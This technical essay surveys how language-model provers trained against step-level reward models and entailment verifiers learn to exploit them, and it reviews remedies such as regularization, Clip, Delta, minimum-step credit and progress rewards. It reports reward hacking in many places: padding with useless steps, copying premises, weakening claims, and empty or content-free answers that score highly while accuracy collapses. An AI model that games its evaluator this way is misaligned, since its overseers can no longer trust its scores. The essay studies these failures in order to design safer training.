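A filter works with whatever steps the prover writes, whereas training on step scores changes what the prover writes. In reinforcement learning, the prover writes many proofs, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned more than usual. If the verifier gives a copied premise 0.99 and a useful inference 0.82, a prover that copies one time in fifty when training starts will copy a little more often after each round. Copying wastes only a few search steps at first, but it eventually becomes routine.

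Training also makes the prover's text increasingly unlike the verifier's training data, so the verifier has to extrapolate. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out this problem for reward models in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*. A verifier that accepts few bad steps in an ordinary test may accept many more from a prover trained against it.

The closest evidence for entailment scores comes from summarization. Nearly all the rest comes from mathematics, where a program can check the final answer.

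### An entailment score as the reward

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, trained a summarizer with an entailment classifier as the judge. The article was the premise and the summary was the conclusion. They saw a risk that this reward alone would teach the model to copy sentences or leave out information, so they added a second term that keeps it close to the original summarizer:

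reward = (1 − α) × log P(entailed) + α × log(P₀(summary) / P(summary))

P(entailed) is the classifier's probability that the summary follows from the article. P(summary) is the probability the model in training gives its own summary, and P₀(summary) is the probability the original summarizer gives the same text. The second term is strongly negative when the model writes something the original summarizer would rarely write. This penalty is called regularization, and a larger α makes it stronger.

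The main test used BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries. The table compares the original 11-billion-parameter summarizer with two versions trained on the reward. The last three rows show the share of "yes" answers from human raters, who judged 100 summaries from each model.

| Measure | Original | α = 0.2 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier calls the summary entailed | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
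| Average length in words | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Summary's words that also appear in the article | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Density (roughly, the average length of a copied run) | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Raters: supported by the article | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Raters: salient | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Raters: concise | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% |

The weakly regularized model wrote summaries that were 18% shorter and took a larger share of their words from the article, without copying long passages. The two trained models also differed in how randomly they chose words during training, so α alone doesn't account for the gap. But when Roit and colleagues varied the two settings separately, weaker regularization still produced shorter summaries, higher entailment scores and a larger share of words from the article.

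Raters preferred the shorter summaries, partly because many of the original ones contained unsupported details. To see how the model had raised its score, Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose label changed during training, nearly always from "not entailed" to "entailed". In 27 of them the model had dropped a detail, such as the offense for which two people were arrested. In 13 it had replaced a detail with something vaguer, such as saying that two astronauts had "returned to Earth" instead of that they had landed in Florida. These changes resemble the way an over-cautious prover weakens its claims.

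The same method failed with a much smaller model of 220 million parameters. Its summaries shrank to about half the length of the human ones while the entailment score kept rising. Roit and colleagues suggest that a small original summarizer is a weak constraint on training because it doesn't give uninformative summaries a low enough probability.

Training also did not correct the errors that the classifier missed. The classifier accepted 94.7% of the best model's summaries, but the raters accepted only 56.6%. Of the 39 summaries that most raters found unsupported, 28 contained an added name, number, place or role. One summary correctly called a man the Irish ambassador, although the article never mentioned his job. The classifier accepted most summaries of this kind.

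The drift towards caution will probably carry over to proofs and do more harm there, because the next inference may need the omitted detail, while a summary can omit a detail and still be a summary. The experiment provides no evidence about padding, because the reward was a single score for the whole text and never rose with the number of sentences.

Regularization should also carry over, but only if the starting prover rarely copies. Suppose a proof step earns the same reward, with α = 0.1 and natural logarithms. If the starting prover and the prover in training are equally likely to write the useful inference, that inference earns 0.9 × ln 0.82 = −0.18. The table shows the reward for a copy that the prover in training now writes half the time.

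| How often the original prover writes the copy | Entailment term | Regularization term | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.01 | 0.1 × ln(0.01 / 0.5) = −0.39 | −0.40 |
| 25% | −0.01 | 0.1 × ln(0.25 / 0.5) = −0.07 | −0.08 |

In the first row, copying earns less than the useful inference, so training discourages it. In the second row, copying earns more because the original prover already copied so often that copying is hardly a change.

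A gentler option is to use the classifier only to choose training examples. When Roit and colleagues discarded the 40% of human summaries that the classifier rejected and used the rest for ordinary supervised training, the entailment rate rose to 74.5%. Length fell by only one word, and the measures of copying barely changed. A prover could likewise be trained on steps that pass both the verifier and a copy filter. This improves validity less than reinforcement learning does, but it puts little pressure on the prover to exploit the verifier.

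### Extra steps that raise a summed reward

Padding becomes the main danger when the reward adds up a score for every step. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, rewarding it for a correct final answer and for each step, as scored by a process reward model. A correct answer was worth 5 and a step up to 1, so six high-scoring steps could earn more than a correct answer.

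The model learned to write long solutions full of correct but unnecessary steps. In one example, about the tenth term of a number sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored above 0.9 without solving anything. Later steps were a single word or an emoji. The process reward model scored these at only 0.12 to 0.20, but any score above zero raised the total, which reached 146. After one pass through the training data, the model answered 11.2% of test problems correctly, down from 24.9% before training.

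Song and colleagues' benchmark showed that process reward models accept most redundant steps. Giving each of these steps a low positive score would not be enough to prevent padding, because a prover can write as many as it likes. A summed reward avoids encouraging padding only if useless steps score zero or less.

Gao and colleagues propose two changes to the reward. Let s_k be the process reward model's score for step k of a solution with K steps. **Clip** subtracts a fixed number η from each score and removes whatever is left above zero:

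reward for step k = min(s_k − η, 0)

**Delta** rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The next-to-last step keeps its whole score, and the last step gets nothing from the process reward model because the check on the answer covers it:

reward for step k = s_k − s_(k+1), for k < K − 1

reward for step K − 1 = s_(K−1)

reward for step K = 0

When these rewards are added up, every score except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel:

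(s₁ − s₂) + (s₂ − s₃) + ... + (s_(K−2) − s_(K−1)) + s_(K−1) = s₁

The total is the first step's score, however many steps follow. Extra steps therefore gain nothing.

An older remedy is a length penalty, which subtracts k × c from the score of step k, so later steps lose more. The table applies all these rules, with η = 0.85 and c = 0.1, to an invented proof with step scores of 0.90, 0.82 and 0.95. It ignores any reward for the answer.

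| Rule | Original proof | Ten copies added, each scoring 0.99 | 0.82 step deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 2.67 | 12.57 | 1.85 |
| Sum with length penalty | 2.07 | 3.47 | 1.55 |
| Clip | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0 |
| Delta | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Padding still raises the prover's total score under this length penalty. A penalty large enough to prevent this would also discourage useful inferences, because a copy usually outscores them. If a copy scores 0.99, the penalty per step must exceed 0.99 to stop the copy from raising the total, and a useful inference that scores 0.82 would then lower the total by more than 0.17. The prover would do best by skipping both. Gao and colleagues padded a sample solution in several ways, and in each case the padded version could score higher than the original despite the length penalty. Averaging the scores over the solution, called length normalization,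 failed when they repeated the last sentence enough times.

Clip gives no reward for copied steps but slightly rewards deleting a step that scores below η, so η determines how cautious the prover becomes. With η = 0.9, the useful inference, which scores 0.82, receives a penalty of 0.08, while the weakened claim, which scores 0.96, receives none, so training favors the weakened claim. With η = 0.8, both receive zero and training favors neither. Setting η equal to the acceptance threshold, and keeping that threshold modest, removes the reward for claiming less than the premises allow.

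Delta's constant total removes the incentive to write more steps, but Delta still favors easier ones. The training update for a step uses the rewards from that step onward, which add up to the step's own score plus the reward for the answer. At any point in the proof, a copied step that scores 0.99 therefore earns more credit than a useful inference that scores 0.82.

The table shows how often the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset after training with each reward. "Most likely answer" means the model always chose its most probable next word, and "sampled answer" means it chose each word at random according to the model's probabilities.

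| Reward | Most likely answer | Sampled answer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Plus summed step scores, after one pass | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Plus Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Plus Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Plus Clip, then Delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

Both rules prevent the collapse. Their advantage over rewarding correct answers alone is small, about one percentage point, but consistent. Across six models, the combined rule improved sampled answers on MATH by 0.4 to 1.8 points over that baseline.

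Padding should also occur in natural-language proofs, since it comes from adding up positive step scores and not from anything specific to mathematics. The remedies carry over only partly, because in these experiments a check on the final answer penalized any solution that stopped too early or chose easy steps that led nowhere. Without that check, Clip gives its highest possible reward, zero, to a prover that writes nothing.

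### Crediting the weakest step

Earlier comparisons of ways to combine step scores favored the minimum or the product over the sum. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, built the minimum into training. Their method, PURE, finds the lowest-scoring step in a solution and gives each step this credit:

credit for step t = the lowest score from step t onward, if t is at or before the weakest step

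credit for step t = 0, if t comes after the weakest step

The reasoning is that the steps before the weakest one helped cause it, while later steps cannot change the minimum. PURE multiplies each score by a weight close to 1 for the lowest score and close to 0 for the others, so the standard training code works unchanged.

An example from Cheng and colleagues shows how taking the minimum step score differs from summing the scores. In a nine-step solution, the first three steps only plan the work and the other six carry it out, with mistakes. Summing makes the planning steps more likely and the mistaken steps less likely, so the model learns to plan and never solve the problem. Taking the minimum makes all nine steps less likely, and it lowers the probability of the first mistaken step the most.

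With summed scores, training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged around 30% over five sets of mathematics problems, down from 39.5% before training. The table gives the average for the minimum rule and two alternatives. "Mixed" combines the step scores with checked answers for a tenth of the 8,000 training problems.

| Starting model | Before training | Step scores, minimum rule | Checked answers only | Mixed |
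|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

The best result, 53.3, depends heavily on one competition set, which appears from its scores to have only 40 problems. The mixed model got 33 of them right, and the other two versions got 24 each. On the remaining four sets, the three versions score almost the same, at 46.0, 45.4 and 45.3. For the two other starting models, however, mixing still gives a lead of 2.5 to 3.5 points on those four sets. Runs that used step scores also needed only about 30% as many updates to match the accuracy of training on checked answers alone.

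Cheng and colleagues describe three ways in which their models earned high step scores without solving problems.

| Behavior | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Planning steps with no solution | Summed scores | The minimum rule |
| A single, extremely long step | A baseline that penalizes additional steps | A baseline computed over a fixed length |
| An empty answer, or one such as "Happy Birthday" | The scorer reads from left to right and doesn't know that nothing follows | Some checked answers |

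A baseline is the average reward of the model's other answers to the same problem, which training subtracts so that only better-than-usual answers become more likely. Cheng and colleagues first subtracted it once per step. Suppose two answers each earn 0.8 in total and the baseline is 0.1 per step. A one-step answer ends up with 0.7 and a ten-step answer with −0.2. The model therefore learned to put everything into one step, which left no separate steps to check. Dividing by the maximum answer length instead removes this bias.

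The empty answers are more worrying for proofs. They eventually appeared in every run that relied on step scores alone, even with the minimum rule. In the run that Cheng and colleagues plot, the step reward rose at around update 270 while the share of correct answers fell sharply. An entailment verifier is at least as vulnerable to this problem, because it receives only a single step and its premises, so its score cannot reflect whether the proof continues.

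Under the minimum rule, copying a step should not change a proof's score either. The rule's weakness should also carry over, because a prover can still raise its lowest step score by splitting a step or weakening a claim.

### Linking each step to the final outcome

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, argue that step rewards go wrong because each one is only loosely connected to whether the solution succeeds. Their method, Conditional Reward Modeling, trains the scorer to estimate h_t. This is the probability, given that all earlier steps were correct, that step t enters a "wrong state", from which the solution can no longer reach the correct answer. The probability that the whole solution of T steps succeeds is then

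S = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × ... × (1 − h_T)

and the reward for step t is log(1 − h_t). The rewards add up to log S, so a model that maximizes them also maximizes the scorer's estimate of success.

Every reward is zero or negative, so extra steps cannot raise the total. By itself, that would make the shortest answer the best, as with Clip, but Zhang and colleagues train the scorer differently. They train it to give a lower S to solutions with wrong answers and to find the step where each one first went wrong. An answer that stops too early should therefore receive a low S, provided the scorer's training data contains such answers.

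Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several scorers and no checked answers. During training they recorded the reward, answer length, accuracy, and a repetition score from 0 to 1 that measures how often an answer repeats sequences of words. With two earlier kinds of scorer, one that judges each step separately and one that ranks each step against its neighbors, the reward climbed quickly while answers grew longer, the repetition score approached its maximum, and accuracy fell. With Conditional Reward Modeling, they found no such collapse, and accuracy kept improving.

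The resulting model solved 77.8% of a 500-problem set, against 76.0% for PURE and 71.6% for the scorer that judges steps separately. Training on checked answers alone reached 76.2%. The model's lead over PURE looks much larger on one year of a difficult competition, 43.3% to 26.6%, but that set has 30 problems, so the difference is five problems.

Phrases such as "let's check" became more frequent during training, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a sign of better reasoning. Under Nie and colleagues' labelling rules, most of those checks would count as redundant. Accuracy also rose, so removing every repeated check during training might remove something that helps the model.

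This method's first-error labels suit natural-language proofs well, because a person reading a proof can often mark the first bad step. Even a small number of these labels helped. When a scorer chose the best of 128 solutions to each problem, accuracy was 38.2% without first-error labels, 47.6% with a tenth of them, and 56.6% with all of them.

The other part is harder to transfer, because S needs a known outcome for each training solution. Zhang and colleagues tested their scorer on biology, business, health, history and physics questions, where it beat the separate step scorer by 2 to 6 points at choosing among 64 finished solutions. But they did not train a model on its rewards in these subjects, so the test provides little evidence about padding.

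### High scores with almost no correct answers

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition problems using only the scores of a process reward model, with no check on answers. They ran the experiment with two scorers, and the model learned to exploit each in a different way.

The first scorer estimates the chance of eventual success, and the reward was its score for the last step. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. To find out what the model had learned, Tiwari and colleagues had a language model reword the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training and 0.472 after rewording. Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, so 43% of the improvement was due to style.

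The second scorer looks for the first error, and the reward was the lowest step score. Within 100 updates, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to answer every problem with the same sentence, in which it said it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no error because it makes no claim. This is the extreme case of an over-cautious proof, and it happened even though taking the lowest step score as the reward protects best against padding.

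The model was small and could solve almost none of the problems at the start. It had little chance to earn reward by reasoning better, so exploiting the scorer was the easiest way to earn more. A stronger prover on easier hypotheses should take longer to start doing this. PURE's models gained about 7 to 10 points from step scores alone before they too began to give empty answers.

Both results should carry over to entailment verifiers. Like the second scorer, a verifier gives high scores to steps without errors, and a sentence such as "armor is armor" follows from any premises. The stylistic gain is also plausible for proofs, since a prover can reuse the premises' words to raise its score from classifiers that respond to words shared by premises and conclusion. Tiwari and colleagues' rewording test is easy to repeat by paraphrasing a newly trained prover's proofs. If the verifier's scores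 fall, some of the gain came from wording.

### Paying for progress

Clip, Delta and the minimum stop padding, but they don't reward a step for being useful. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) describes a different approach for mathematics, which rewards each step by how much closer it brings the solution to success.

 Its researchers take solutions that a model has written and have the same model finish them several times from intermediate points. The share of attempts that succeed estimates the chance of success at each point, and a step's progress is the change in that chance. For the circuit proof used earlier, with invented numbers, the rewards would be these:

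| Step | Chance of finishing the proof afterwards | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | 0.30 | |
| A suit of armor conducts electricity | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Metal conducts electricity (copied) | 0.60 | 0 |
| A suit of armor can complete a circuit | 0.90 | 0.30 |

The copy earns nothing. As with information gain, neither padding nor splitting can raise the total by itself.

*Rewarding Progress* reports that, for language models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, training with these rewards was six times as data-efficient as training on final answers alone. With the same amount of computation, a search guided by progress was also more than 8% more accurate than generating complete solutions and choosing among them.

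Penalties for repetition are easier to add, but a prover can learn to get around them. Cheng and colleagues saw one training run collapse within five updates after long, repetitive answers began to pass the check for correctness. They then used a program to detect repeated text and gave such answers no reward, but this helped little because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the program could not detect. An exact-match copy filter used as a training penalty would probably fail in the same way, since the prover could switch to paraphrases.

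Whether progress rewards carry over from mathematics to entailment trees depends on how a finished proof is checked. In mathematics, a program compares the answer with the known one. For an entailment tree, the only available test may be whether the verifier accepts every step. The estimated chance of success then includes the verifier's mistakes, so a step that makes a flawed proof more likely to be accepted will count as progress.

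### A reward for proofs with no answer to check

A model that solves a mathematics problem has to find the answer, so a correct answer is evidence of good reasoning. A prover, by contrast, usually receives the hypothesis at the start and can write it as the last line of any proof. Rewarding the prover for reaching the hypothesis therefore prevents empty proofs but doesn't ensure that the argument is sound.

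Multiple-choice questions are a partial substitute. The prover tries to prove each answer option, and the system checks whether the best-scoring proof supports the correct one. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that such a check may help even when applied to a tenth of the training problems, although they tested this only in mathematics.

The evidence supports a reward with the following parts. None of these studies trained an entailment prover with this combination, so it is a starting point.

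1. **Remove copies and restatements before scoring.** Give them zero, not a large penalty, so that the prover can still risk a legitimate rewording. Use an entailment test in both directions as well as string matching, because the prover will learn to paraphrase.
2. **Reward only complete proofs**, which reach the hypothesis from the listed facts. Otherwise an empty proof can earn the maximum.
3. **Give no credit for scores above the acceptance threshold.** Clip does this when η equals the threshold. A weakened claim at 0.96 then earns no more than a useful inference at 0.82, as long as the threshold is below 0.82.
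4. **Include false hypotheses**, such as the wrong options of multiple-choice questions, and penalize accepted proofs of them. This is the main protection against a prover that learns to exploit the verifier's errors.
5. **Keep the prover close to its starting point**, and choose a starting prover that seldom copies.

Progress rewards could be added later for hypotheses with a reliable check. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude that step scorers help more in choosing among solutions than in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards sometimes work better. Without any outcome check, it may therefore be better to leave the prover untrained and use the verifier only in the search.

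A rising average reward is weak evidence that the prover is improving, because the reward also rose in most of the failures described here. The designer should also track the average number of steps, the share of copies before filtering, the depth of proofs on a fixed set of hypotheses, and the verdicts of people or a second verifier not used in training. A rising reward with more steps suggests padding, and a rising reward with shallower proofs suggests over-caution. The collapse that Cheng and colleagues reported took only five updates, so it makes sense to run these checks often and save the prover each time.
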